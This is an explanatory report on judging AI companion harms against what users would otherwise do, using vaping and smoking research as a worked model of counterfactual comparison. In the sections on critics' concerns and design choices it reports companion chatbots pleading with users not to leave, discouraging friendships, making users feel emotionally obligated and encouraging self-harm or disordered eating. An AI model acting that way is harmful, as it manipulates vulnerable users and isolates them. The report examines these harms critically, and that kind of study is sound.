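# Judging the harms of AI companions against what users would otherwise do

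## Harmful compared with what

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. The makers of Replika, an app launched in 2017, market it as a companion. OpenAI mostly presents ChatGPT as a tool for getting things done, but many people confide in it. Researchers, regulators and the companies are trying to work out whether these products harm their users. To do that, they need some idea of what those users would otherwise do, which is hard to find out.

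This report defines AI companions by how people use them because marketing is a poor guide to that use. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika and interviewed 30. They found some people using Replika as a writing assistant and some using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

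A user who lives alone might talk to a chatbot for an hour after dinner about a falling-out at work and go to bed feeling somewhat better. Without the chatbot, she could, for example, have scrolled through social media, posted about the falling-out on a forum and waited for strangers to reply, called a friend, or done nothing much and either brooded or gone to bed early.

If she would otherwise have rung the friend, who would have listened and perhaps asked her over at the weekend, the chatbot left her worse off, and it is fair to say that it harmed her. The same conversation did not harm her if she would otherwise have scrolled until midnight and felt worse. Posting on the forum could have been better or worse than the chatbot, depending on who replied. So could doing nothing, since an early night may well be better than an hour with a chatbot, while an hour of brooding probably isn't.

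The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same person without the product. Nobody can observe it, so anyone running a study or an assessment has to pick an alternative to measure the product against, called the *comparator*. The comparator may differ from the counterfactual. For example, a phone call to a friend is a good comparator for a study, but it isn't this woman's counterfactual if she has no friend she would call at ten at night.

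*Substitution* means that she uses the chatbot in place of something else she would have done. *Added use* means that she talks to the chatbot without giving up anything else, so she still rings the friend. Much of the worry about companions is that they substitute for people, but evidence on how often that happens is limited. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey by the polling company Gallup of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, but Gallup's researchers warned that this could not settle whether AI supplements human relationships or substitutes for them.

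### The net effect

One user has one counterfactual. A product with a million users has a mixture of them, and an assessment of the product has to deal with the mixture. The *diversion share* of an alternative is the fraction of users who would turn to it if the product were not there. As long as "nothing" counts as an alternative, the shares add up to one. (Added use goes under "nothing" too, because those users would have had the same evening minus the chatbot.) The net effect is then:

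**net effect = outcome with the companion − sum over all alternatives of (diversion share × outcome of that alternative)**

The outcome can be anything measurable, such as a loneliness score. Each outcome needs its own calculation, because a companion could improve people's mood this month but leave them with fewer friends next year. An average can also hide differences between users. The net effect is zero if the chatbot affects nobody, but also if it helps half its users and hurts the other half equally.

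In the second half of the formula, the outcome of scrolling has to be the outcome for the people who would otherwise scroll, who may differ from everyone else. The World Happiness Report (2026) gives an example from general internet use. People who described themselves as highly socially active experienced more negative effects, which is consistent with the internet displacing time they would have spent with others offline. The same hour online displaces less of that time for someone with no social plans.

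Diversion shares are the weakest part of the calculation. Existing surveys come close to measuring them but don't quite do it. According to Gault, six in ten of the young people in the Gallup study often or always scroll when they are lonely, and those who scroll rate it about as helpful as those who see someone in person rate doing that. Scrolling could well account for a large share, then, and it may be a less bad alternative than critics of social media would expect. But these answers describe what young people in general do when lonely, not what companion users would do without their companion.

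Stated preferences have a similar problem, since users who would rather talk to a friend may not have one available at the time. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 59% of American companion users would rather have a conversation with friends or family than with AI. Another 11% preferred AI, and 27% valued both about equally.

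### The simplest case: smoking and vaping

Tobacco researchers have argued over a version of this problem for years, and there the arithmetic is easy enough to do by hand. Set the harm of smoking at 1 and the harm of using no nicotine at 0. Vaping falls somewhere between, at *r*. (How large *r* really is remains in dispute, and much of the evidence comes from smokers who switched.)

Suppose that a share *s* of the people who vape would smoke if they couldn't vape, and that the rest would use no nicotine. Without vaping, the group's average harm would be *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0 = *s*. With vaping, it is *r*. Vaping therefore changes average harm by *r* − *s*, so it lowers total harm only when *s* is greater than *r*.

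When *r* is 0.05, vaping reduces total harm if more than one in twenty vapers would otherwise smoke. When *r* is 0.5, the share must be more than half. Suppose 30 out of 100 vapers would otherwise smoke. Without vaping, the group's total harm is 30. With vaping, it is 5 if *r* is 0.05 and 50 if *r* is 0.5, so vaping either prevents 25 units of harm or adds 20. Two experts who agree about who vapes and why could still disagree about whether vaping reduces harm, just because they disagree about *r*.

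The rule doesn't hold for people who both smoke and vape. Suppose the 30 would-be smokers smoke as much as before and also vape, and the two harms simply add. Even at *r* = 0.05, the total is 30 + 5 = 35, which is worse than the 30 without vaping, although *s* is six times as large as *r*. If they smoke less, the total falls by an amount that depends on how much harm each cigarette they gave up would have done. The rule also leaves out anyone who takes up smoking because they vaped first.

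Companions are harder to assess than the tobacco product. That product has one alternative that is worse and one that is better, so the result depends on the share of users who would otherwise choose the worse one. For companions, an evening alone without a chatbot is not obviously harmless. Seeing a friend may be better than being alone and visiting a hostile forum may be worse, but where the companion ranks among these is disputed. An assessor has to estimate how many users would turn to each alternative and how it would affect them, and any of these estimates can be wrong.

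### Offering, designing and taking away

The right comparator also depends on the decision. A company considering whether to offer a companion at all should compare it with a world that lacks the product, and the formula applies as it stands. The diversion shares still depend on who is deciding. If one company holds back, many of its would-be users will presumably go to a rival's chatbot, so the rival belongs on the list with a large share. A legislature considering a ban on the whole category would remove the legal rivals too, so its list looks more like the four evenings above.

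For design decisions, the useful comparison is with the same chatbot designed differently. A team choosing whether its chatbot should plead with users who try to say goodbye already knows that the product will exist, so it needs to compare the chatbot with and without the pleading. Knox and colleagues include this kind of comparison in their definition of harm, under which a companion harms people if they are worse off overall than they would have been *either* with no companion *or* with a more responsibly designed one. Their example is a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people. The user might still be better off with it than with no companion, but by this definition it harms them if a better design would not have interfered with their friendships.

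That is a demanding standard, since one can nearly always imagine a better design. Knox and colleagues soften it by not counting a failure to benefit someone as a harm. But when the comparison is with a product that would have helped more, it isn't obvious where a missed benefit stops and a harm starts.

The comparison changes again when someone proposes taking away a companion that people already have. They cannot go back to never having had it. Some will suffer a *withdrawal effect*, meaning distress at losing something they rely on. Others may have let friendships lapse, so they have worse alternatives than they did at the start. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, enough users complained that the company temporarily restored it, as Manoli and colleagues recount. Most companion users don't expect to react so strongly. In the Elon University survey, 24% said they would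 miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Even if a company should never have launched a product, it may still be wrong to switch it off overnight.

### Who uses companions, and what critics fear

Estimates of how many people use AI companions range from about 4% to more than half, mostly because pollsters ask different questions of different age groups. At the low end, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

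The May 2026 Elon University survey put the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet. Its definition includes people who use AI to amuse themselves, as 66% of that group did. Fewer used it for advice on personal matters (38%), to discuss their feelings (32%), when lonely (20%) or for romantic chat (9%). That means about 9% of all adult internet users discuss their feelings with AI and about 5% turn to it when lonely. These numbers are close to Pew's, so the two surveys mostly agree when their definitions are similar.

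In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that one person in three had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, with nearly 10% doing so weekly and 4% daily. These figures come from eWEEK's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), whose headline considerably overstates them. Young people report more use. A third of Gallup's respondents had used AI as a companion, and Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 52% of US teenagers interacted with AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025.

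People's own labels don't settle whether they use a chatbot as a companion either. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personas. Only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words.

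Critics mainly allege that AI companions make users dependent, reduce their human contact and give harmful advice. Zhang and colleagues collect examples of Replika users who felt that their chatbot had emotional needs they were obliged to meet, and of character chatbots that encouraged self-harm or disordered eating. In the Elon University survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said it discourages them from talking with other people.

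Each of these allegations has to be judged against what the user would otherwise have done. A chatbot can displace human contact only if the user would otherwise have had some. Its bad advice may be worse or better than what a forum would have offered, and social media can also be hard to stop using. But Cathy Fang, who led a study of ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, told AI Frontiers that people on social media or in online games are still dealing with other people, whereas a chatbot user deals only with the bot (*A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, 2025).

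Opinion polls tend not to specify what chatbots should be compared with. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey whose headline question named no alternative. On loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Some respondents may have compared chatbots with talking to a good friend, and others with being alone.

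### Separating cause from association

Simply comparing users with non-users will not show the net effect because of *confounding*, where a difference the groups would have had anyway creates a misleading association. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship and also reported lower well-being. Companionship users could therefore look worse off even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

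*Randomisation* assigns people to groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers gave them. Researchers usually express the effect in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

A randomised trial still measures only the comparison its designers chose. In a study led by Fang, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some by voice and some by text. Heavy users ended up lonelier, but people chose how far to go beyond the five minutes, and Fang said it was unclear whether loneliness caused the heavy use or resulted from it. She also suggested that future studies include a group with no AI. This study had no such group, so the researchers could compare voice with text, but not using ChatGPT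 with spending the time some other way.

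## Smokers who switched to e-cigarettes

Tobacco researchers have made the kind of comparison that Fang's study lacked. They have tested e-cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid into an aerosol that the user inhales, against nicotine patches, counselling and no help at all. This work is based on *harm reduction*, the idea that some people will keep doing something dangerous whatever they are told, so it may be worth offering them a less dangerous way to do it.

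In tobacco, the idea goes back at least to the British psychiatrist Michael Russell. People smoke largely for the nicotine, but the tar does much of the damage. In *Low-tar medium-nicotine cigarettes*, Russell (1976) doubted that people who couldn't stop smoking would switch to cigarettes with hardly any nicotine. Tar and nicotine levels were closely correlated (0.93) in the British brands of the time, so a smoker who wanted less tar had to accept less nicotine. Russell proposed cutting the average tar yield from 18 mg to about 6 mg while keeping nicotine at 1.0 to 1.2 mg.

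Russell used ordinary cigarettes as his comparison because he was writing about people who would otherwise keep smoking them. *A fresh look at tobacco harm reduction* quotes a later passage in which he made a similar case for snuff. He thought smokers who switched would greatly reduce their risk of lung cancer and bronchitis in exchange for a slightly higher risk of cancer behind the nose. E-cigarettes take the argument further because they deliver nicotine without burning tobacco.

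### Where "95% less harmful" came from

Lung cancer takes decades to develop and e-cigarettes only went on sale in 2006, so nobody could work out how dangerous they were by counting deaths. In *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach*, Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2014) relied on expert judgement instead. MCDA, or multi-criteria decision analysis, is a method for combining scores on very different scales. Their panel met in London for two days in July 2013 and scored 12 nicotine products on 14 kinds of harm, seven to the user, such as fatal disease and dependence, and seven to everyone else, such as second-hand smoke and economic cost.

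On each criterion, the panel gave 100 to the most harmful product, and zero meant no harm. A product that scored 50 was supposed to be half as harmful as the worst. The panel then set a weight for each criterion by asking how large the gap was between the best and worst products, and how much that gap mattered. For example, they judged that the gap in economic cost mattered 70% as much as the largest gap among the harms to users. A product's total was then:

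**overall harm = sum over the 14 criteria of (weight × score)**

With the weights adding up to 1, cigarettes scored 99.6, small cigars 67, e-cigarettes 4 and nicotine patches and similar products about 2.

Some of the harms to others in these totals depend on how many people in the world use a product, so the totals don't quite compare one person smoking with one person vaping. This is also why small cigars scored so much lower than cigarettes. When Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, announced in 2015 that vaping was around 95% less harmful than smoking, it used only the panel's scores for harm to users. *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) confirms this and endorses the calculation. The 95% figure puts *r* at 0.05 in the break-even rule for smoking and vaping.

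### The dispute over the number

That 2016 article was a reply to an editorial in *The Lancet* that had criticised the panel for thin evidence, reliance on opinion and possible bias. The panel had already acknowledged in its original paper that there was a "lack of hard evidence" for most products on most of the criteria, and no formal criterion for choosing the experts. One member had consulted for an e-cigarette distributor, and another had connections with a company associated with British American Tobacco. The editors who published the original paper knew about the second connection and added a note explaining that the company made products for quitting smoking.

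In their reply, Nutt and colleagues argued that people had bought millions of e-cigarettes without much sign of serious harm, and that this was itself evidence. They also said that panel members had to defend their scores to each other, and that the results barely changed when they varied the scores and weights. The first argument is reasonable for harms that appear quickly, but nine years of sales is too short a period to show much about cancer. Varying the inputs is a good way to check whether a few disagreements mattered, but it can't catch a mistake that the whole panel shared.

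The psychologist Thomas Eissenberg and five co-authors challenged the 2013 estimate again in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2020. They argued that devices had become more powerful since 2013 and exposed users to more toxicants, and that liquids with nicotine salts let people inhale much more nicotine, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Claim questioned* (2020). They also cited newer evidence that the liquids' main ingredients inflame human lungs, according to VCU News' *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid*. They concluded that the estimate "cannot be valid today", as quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Article Definitively Refutes Claim that E-Cigarettes are 95% Safer than Cigarettes*.

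This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure from 2013, though it doesn't show that vaping is anywhere near as dangerous as smoking. By Russell's reasoning, a device that delivers more nicotine is a better substitute for cigarettes, even if it is also more addictive for someone who never smoked.

Attempts to replace the panel's judgement with measurements have had mixed results. *A Comparative Health Risk Assessment of Electronic Cigarettes and Conventional Cigarettes* (2017) supported Public Health England's claim by a different method, but warned that the scarcity of long-term data probably biased the scores for e-cigarettes towards low risk. Another approach uses *biomarkers*, measurable signs in the body such as traces of toxicants in urine. Nutt and colleagues called the early biomarker studies broadly reassuring. Wilson, Summers and colleagues, a team from New Zealand and Australia,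 later used biomarker data to estimate relative harm, but withdrew the estimate. In *Correction* (2022), they explain that the data and their own assumptions were "too problematic" to support a number.

Studies of actual illness are scarce too. *How effective are electronic cigarettes for reducing respiratory and cardiovascular risk* (2020) pooled the few available and found that smokers who had switched had about 40% lower odds of respiratory problems than people who still smoked, and no difference in cardiovascular problems. These reductions are far smaller than 95%, but people who switch already have years of smoking damage, so the studies would understate the difference between a lifetime of vaping and a lifetime of smoking. The results may be closer to what a middle-aged smoker can expect from switching in the short run. Confounding could also bias them in either direction, because the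 studies compare people who chose to switch with people who didn't.

Vaping is therefore quite likely to be much less harmful than smoking, though it is unclear by how much. In Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* (2026), Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, senior author of the largest review of the trials, says there is "very strong evidence" that regulated e-cigarettes are substantially less harmful. For someone who would otherwise keep smoking, switching completely is worthwhile whether *r* is 0.05 or 0.4. But the exact figure matters a great deal for a population that includes young people who never smoked.

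Much of the public doesn't accept even the general claim, and smokers who reject it have little reason to switch. *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) reports that 54% of adults in a 2026 survey by Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a British charity, thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

### What the trials compared

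A less harmful product only helps smokers if they use it instead of cigarettes. *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj, 2019) tested this with 886 adults who had gone to English stop-smoking services. Half got an e-cigarette starter pack. The others chose from nicotine-replacement products such as patches, gum and sprays, free for up to three months, and 88% of them used a combination. Everyone had weekly one-to-one support for at least four weeks.

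After a year, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the nicotine-replacement group. Participants counted as having stopped if they had smoked no more than five cigarettes since two weeks after their quit date and passed a breath test for carbon monoxide. The researchers counted anyone they lost touch with as still smoking. Participants knew which product they had, so those given nicotine replacement may have tried less hard, although the trial only accepted people without a strong preference. Cough and phlegm also declined more in the e-cigarette group.

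The two groups weren't completely separate, because people given patches could still buy an e-cigarette. Of the 44 successful quitters in that group, nine were vaping at the end of the year. When Hajek and colleagues removed quitters who were using the other group's product, the gap in quit rates widened slightly, to 17.7% against 8.0%.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pools trials like this one and updates its review regularly. The August 2026 edition covers 80 trials with 29,861 adult smokers. According to Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, 8 to 10 in every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit might succeed for at least six months. How impressive that is depends on the comparator:

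| Comparator | Quitters per 100 with the comparator | Extra quitters per 100 with nicotine e-cigarettes | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum | 6 | about 4 | high |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 6 | about 2 | moderate |
| Counselling alone, or no help | 5 | 3 to 5 | low |

The first row is the most relevant comparison for a clinic that already hands out patches. The second row isolates the effect of the nicotine, because both groups have a device to hold and puff on. This helps explain why e-cigarettes work, but few smokers are choosing between a vape with nicotine and one without. The third row best matches a smoker who would otherwise try to quit alone, but its evidence is the weakest, partly because everyone in those trials knew whether they had been given anything.

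Even the first row covers very different kinds of treatment. As Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal, the review's pooled result does not establish that vaping beats the best version of nicotine replacement, which combines a patch with a faster-acting product and counselling. But most of the comparison group in Hajek's trial had roughly that treatment, and the e-cigarette group still did better.

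The direction of these results is fairly robust. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2026), an overview of 14 earlier reviews, found that all 21 of their pooled comparisons favoured nicotine e-cigarettes, though many of the reviews drew on the same trials. The benefit is modest. About 90 in 100 people fail to quit even with an e-cigarette, according to Cochrane Deutschland's *Aktualisierter Cochrane Review* (2026).

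The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of comparator. In Hajek's trial, 80% of the successful quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping after a year, while 9% of those in the other group were still using nicotine replacement. If the goal is to give up nicotine altogether, the result reverses, because at most 16 of the 438 people in the e-cigarette group had done so, compared with at least 31 of 446 in the other group. Murray, Evison and Callister (2022), in *Nicotine or tobacco abstinence?*, raise the same issue about a later meta-analysis and chart how the net harm depends on the assumed ratio of vaping's harm to smoking's.

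### Smoking and vaping at once

Many people who take up vaping keep smoking, which researchers call *dual use*. In Hajek's trial, 173 people in the e-cigarette group were vaping after a year, and only 63 of them had stopped smoking for the whole year. Some of the other 110 had probably quit later in the year, but most were presumably still smoking as well.

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If smoking still counts as 1 and vaping as *r*, and nicotine replacement is harmless, then every 100 people given nicotine replacement have a total harm of 90.1, because 90.1 of them didn't quit smoking. Of every 100 given e-cigarettes, 82.0 didn't quit and 14.4 quit but still vaped, so their total harm is 82.0 + 14.4 × *r*. By this estimate, e-cigarettes cause less total harm as long as *r* is below about 0.56.

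If the other 110 vapers all smoked as much as ever, and the harm of vaping came on top, that would add another 25.1 × *r* to the e-cigarette group's harm and lower the threshold to about 0.2. At *r* = 0.05, the e-cigarette group's harm is still lower, at 84.0 against 90.1. At *r* = 0.3, it would be higher than the other group's. This is a harsh assumption, because some of these people had cut down. Among participants who didn't quit in the second half of the year, 12.8% of the e-cigarette group had at least halved their smoking, compared with 7.4% of the other group.

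Cutting down may bring less benefit than it appears to. Harm from smoking depends on how many years someone smokes as well as how much, so a person who halves their cigarettes but smokes for ten years longer could end up no better off. Dual use might be a stage on the way to quitting, but Hajek and colleagues say it is unclear whether people who cut down are more likely to stop later. *Electronic cigarettes and health outcomes* (2023), a review of the global evidence, notes that older vapers are generally long-term smokers who still smoke, which makes it hard for researchers to tell which product caused their illnesses.

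### Light cigarettes

Smokers had been offered a supposedly safer product before: "light" cigarettes, which had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. The tar ratings came from machines that took standard puffs with the holes open, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes to get their usual dose of nicotine.

ASH and the newspaper *The Observer* had a British government laboratory repeat the machine tests with the holes blocked. Measured tar rose by up to twelve times, with Silk Cut Ultra going from 1 mg to 12 mg, about the same as a standard Benson & Hedges. This is an extreme case, since a smoker may cover only some of the holes. According to ASH, internal documents released in American lawsuits show that tobacco companies had known about the effect for many years and had designed cigarettes to give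 low readings on machines and high yields to people.

Russell's argument helps explain what went wrong. Light cigarettes reduced tar and nicotine together, which gave smokers a reason to compensate. His own proposal kept the nicotine, so it would have given them less reason to. But he relied on published yields. He estimated that many British smokers could cut their tar by more than 20% just by changing brand, which would hold only if they smoked the new brand the same way as the old one.

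ASH also worried that people concerned about their health were switching to light cigarettes instead of quitting. For those people, the right comparison was with quitting, and even a cigarette that actually delivered less tar would have left them worse off.

### From smokers to companion users

Companion developers could make the light-cigarette mistake by testing a chatbot in short, scripted conversations and assuming that people will use it that way at home. A limit on conversation length, for example, would do little if lonely users started another conversation. Eissenberg's objection also applies, perhaps with more force, because a company can change the model behind a companion overnight, and last year's safety estimate would then be for a different product.

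Everyone in the Cochrane trials smoked, so Nicola Lindson, the review's lead author, could call smoking "the most important comparison to make for people who are still smoking tobacco". No single activity is the alternative for all AI companion users, so a harm-reduction argument might work for some of them and not for others. Anyone claiming that a companion is "95% less harmful" would need to specify the alternative.

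Smokers gain most by giving up cigarettes completely rather than partly. But replacing friends completely with an AI companion could be the worst outcome for users, because they would lose whatever their friends had provided.

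## Young people who vape: led into smoking or kept from it

Without e-cigarettes, most of the smokers in the Cochrane trials would have kept smoking. It is much harder to say whether a 16-year-old who vapes and has never smoked would otherwise be smoking by now or using no nicotine. The dispute over youth vaping is largely about the share of vapers who would otherwise smoke, which is *s* in the break-even rule.

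Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later. The Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH) is a US survey that repeatedly interviews the same people over several years. Among 12- to 17-year-olds who had never smoked, 19.2% of those who had tried vaping had tried a cigarette by the next interview, compared with 4.0% of those who had not tried vaping. *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) includes this result in a systematic review of 126 studies.

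Researchers usually express such gaps as an *odds ratio*. The odds of smoking are the share of people who smoke divided by the share who don't. Here the odds are 19.2/80.8, or about 0.24, for vapers and 4.0/96.0, or about 0.042, for non-vapers. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 5.7. If vapers and non-vapers were equally likely to try smoking, the ratio would be 1.

In 2017 Soneji and colleagues pooled nine US studies of this kind. Before adjustment for other differences between vapers and non-vapers, the studies' odds ratios ranged from 3.5 to 11.2. Lee, Coombs and Afolalu (2019) report in *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* that, after adjustment, the pooled odds ratio for people who had never smoked was 3.62. In their newer review, Begh and colleagues found an association in the same direction in nearly all the large studies,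 but the studies differed too much to calculate an average.

### Gateway, common liability and diversion

The *gateway* hypothesis is that vaping causes some young people to smoke who otherwise never would have. Selya (2024), in *The “Gateway” hypothesis*, doubts that this happens but lists several ways it could. Vapers could become dependent on nicotine and look for more of it, get used to inhaling, or come to see smoking as more acceptable.

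The rival explanation is *common liability*, a disposition that makes someone likely to take up both vaping and smoking. Teenagers who like taking risks, feel anxious or have friends who use nicotine are more likely both to vape and to smoke. Many of them would have smoked whether or not they vaped first. A third possibility is *diversion*, where vaping keeps people from smoking.

Vaping can lead some teenagers to smoke and keep others from smoking. Suppose that out of 100 teenagers who vape, vaping leads 5 to smoke who wouldn't have, and keeps 10 from smoking who would have. Vaping is then a gateway to smoking for 5 of them, but the group still has five fewer smokers than it would have had without vaping. US regulators have to weigh both groups when they decide whether a vape can go on sale.

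Phillips (2015) points out in *Gateway Effects* that vaping is a gateway only if it leads someone to smoke who otherwise would not have. If vaping leads a teenager to her first cigarette, but she would have accepted one from a friend a month later and become a smoker anyway, vaping only affected when she started. Phillips also finds a gateway hard to imagine, because someone who had decided against smoking would have to find a less harmful product she likes and then move on to the one she had rejected. This assumes that her preferences stay much the same. Nicotine dependence could change them, which Phillips acknowledges but considers improbable.

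### Comparing like with like

The obvious test for common liability is to compare vapers with otherwise similar non-vapers, which researchers call *adjusting* for the differences between them. Lee and colleagues use an invented population to show what happens if researchers miss a difference. They assume that vaping has no effect on smoking, but that some trait makes teenagers more likely to do both. About 45% of vapers have the trait, compared with 14% of non-vapers. Of the teenagers with the trait, 17% take up smoking, compared with 5% of the rest. As a result, 10.5% of vapers and 6.7% of non-vapers take up smoking, an odds ratio of 1.63 even though vaping has no effect. This is far below 5.7, so one trait of this strength can't explain the whole association, but several together might.

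Sun and colleagues, whose 2022 study is in Begh's review, adjusted for more and more traits in five successive pairs of PATH interviews. They began with basic demographics and ended with a model that also included contact with tobacco users, openness to trying cigarettes, and risky behaviour. The table gives their odds ratios for young people who had ever vaped:

| Interview years | Trying a cigarette, adjusted for demographics only | Trying a cigarette, fully adjusted | Smoking in the past 30 days, fully adjusted |
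|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 5.55 | 2.09 | 1.41 |
| 2014–2016 | 5.93 | 2.10 | 1.41 |
| 2015–2017 | 5.53 | 2.25 | 2.16 |
| 2016–2018 | 4.96 | 1.40 | 1.11 |
| 2017–2019 | 4.07 | 1.35 | 1.21 |

Adjustment removed most of the association, and in the last two rows the remainder could easily be due to chance. Begh's review includes 19 large studies that tested whether having ever vaped predicts starting to smoke. Only one found no significant link, and its researchers had adjusted for an estimate of each person's general tendency to use tobacco products.

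Supporters of the gateway hypothesis can point to studies where adjustment made little difference. In a British cohort followed since infancy, members who had vaped by age 14 had 5.31 times the odds of having smoked by 17 as those who had not, and adjustment only reduced this to 5.25. The US National Academies of Sciences argued in 2018 that confounding was unlikely to explain the whole association, because adjustment did not consistently shrink it. In three of Soneji's nine studies, the odds ratio rose after adjustment, but two of those three were so imprecise that their confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) extended above 30, so the rise may mean very little.

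Researchers can also adjust for too much. If vaping makes a teenager more open to cigarettes, comparing her only with non-vapers who are equally open to them removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. But they can't adjust for traits that nobody measured. Selya cites a count of 34 shared risk factors, and none of the studies that support a gateway had adjusted for most of them.

In seven of the nine studies that checked, vaping was more strongly associated with later smoking among the young people who had seemed least likely to smoke. In a 2020 PATH study, for example, vaping was associated with 4.6 times the odds of later smoking among those who had not intended to smoke, and 1.6 times among those who had. We would expect this pattern if vaping drew in people who would otherwise have avoided cigarettes. But the vapers might already have been more inclined to smoke in ways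 the questionnaire missed. Also, when hardly anyone in the comparison group smokes, a few extra smokers among the vapers are enough to produce a large odds ratio.

### The first product, and smoking that lasts

A teenager who would otherwise have tried cigars is a poor match for one who would never have touched nicotine, so some researchers compare young people by the product they used first. In a PATH study by Berry and colleagues (2019), those who had already used e-cigarettes had 4.09 times the odds of later trying a cigarette, compared with those who had used no tobacco product. Those who had used some other product had 3.84 times the odds. For current smoking, the odds were 2.75 times as high after e-cigarettes and 3.43 times as high after other products. E-cigarettes therefore don't seem to be special, which fits common liability but also fits the view that any nicotine product can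 lead to smoking.

Shahab and colleagues (2021) found that teenagers who tried e-cigarettes first were less likely to have ever smoked than those who started with another tobacco product. This is useful evidence about vapers who would otherwise have started with something else. But the gateway hypothesis is about vapers who would otherwise have used nothing, and comparing first products can't show how many there are. The study also relied on teenagers' memories of what they had tried first.

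Trying a cigarette once does little harm, so it matters whether vapers go on to smoke regularly. In Sun's fully adjusted results, vaping was less strongly associated with smoking in the past 30 days than with trying a cigarette, and the 30-day association was statistically significant in only one of the five rows. But Pierce and colleagues (2021) found that 10% of young people who had ever vaped later smoked daily, compared with 3% of those who hadn't, and the gap was still seven percentage points after adjustment. In a later study, Sun and colleagues (2023) estimated that 3.2% of recent vapers took up smoking and kept at it, compared with 1.3% of others, but couldn't rule out a true difference of zero. Counting only regular smokers gives a better idea of how much the association matters for health, but it doesn't separate a gateway from common liability, because a strong enough disposition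 could also lead to daily smoking.

### Smoking rates while vaping spread

If vaping led many young people to start smoking, smoking should have become more common as vaping spread, or at least declined more slowly. Between 2011 and 2019, the share of US teenagers who had vaped in the past month rose from 1.5% to 27.5%, while the share who had smoked fell from 16% to under 6% (Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*). But teenage smoking was already falling, so researchers have to estimate how fast it would have fallen without vaping.

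Studies of whether vaping leads young people into smoking or keeps them from it have reached different answers, sometimes from the same data. Levy and colleagues (2019) found in five national surveys that the decline in smoking sped up two- to fourfold after 2014. Harrell and colleagues (2022) used one of those surveys and found a large drop between 2013 and 2014, followed by a decline of 0.37 percentage points a year, about half the earlier pace of 0.75. The slowdown could mean that vaping leads some young people into smoking, though a decline of 0.75 points a year is also harder to sustain as smoking approaches zero.

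The trends are fairly good evidence against a large net gateway effect. They can't rule out a small one, because many other things affect teenage smoking and because Lee and colleagues calculate that even a strong gateway effect would produce a much smaller rise in the overall smoking rate. The trends also can't show whether the teenagers who stopped taking up cigarettes were the same kind of teenagers who took up vaping.

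### When e-cigarettes became harder to buy

Cohort studies compare people who chose to vape with people who chose not to. A new law can make vaping harder for everyone in one place, whatever their disposition, but not elsewhere. Researchers can then compare how much smoking changed in the two places, a method called *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that smoking would have changed by the same amount in both places without the law.

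San Francisco's ban on flavoured tobacco products, including flavoured e-cigarettes, was an early test. Cadham, Liber and colleagues (2022) recount the dispute over its effects in *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery systems*. Abigail Friedman, a health policy researcher at Yale, found that the odds of recent smoking among the city's high-school students roughly doubled relative to other school districts (odds ratio 2.24). Critics replied that the survey took place before the city began to enforce the ban. They also pointed out, without a formal analysis, that both vaping and smoking had apparently fallen in neighbouring Oakland after a narrower restriction. Friedman then used the date when the ban took legal effect and still found the increase.

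The critics' objection is serious. If shops kept selling flavoured vapes until enforcement began, the ban could hardly have pushed students towards cigarettes, and redoing the analysis with another date doesn't show whether the shops kept selling them. San Francisco is also a single city, so other events there at the time could have affected the result.

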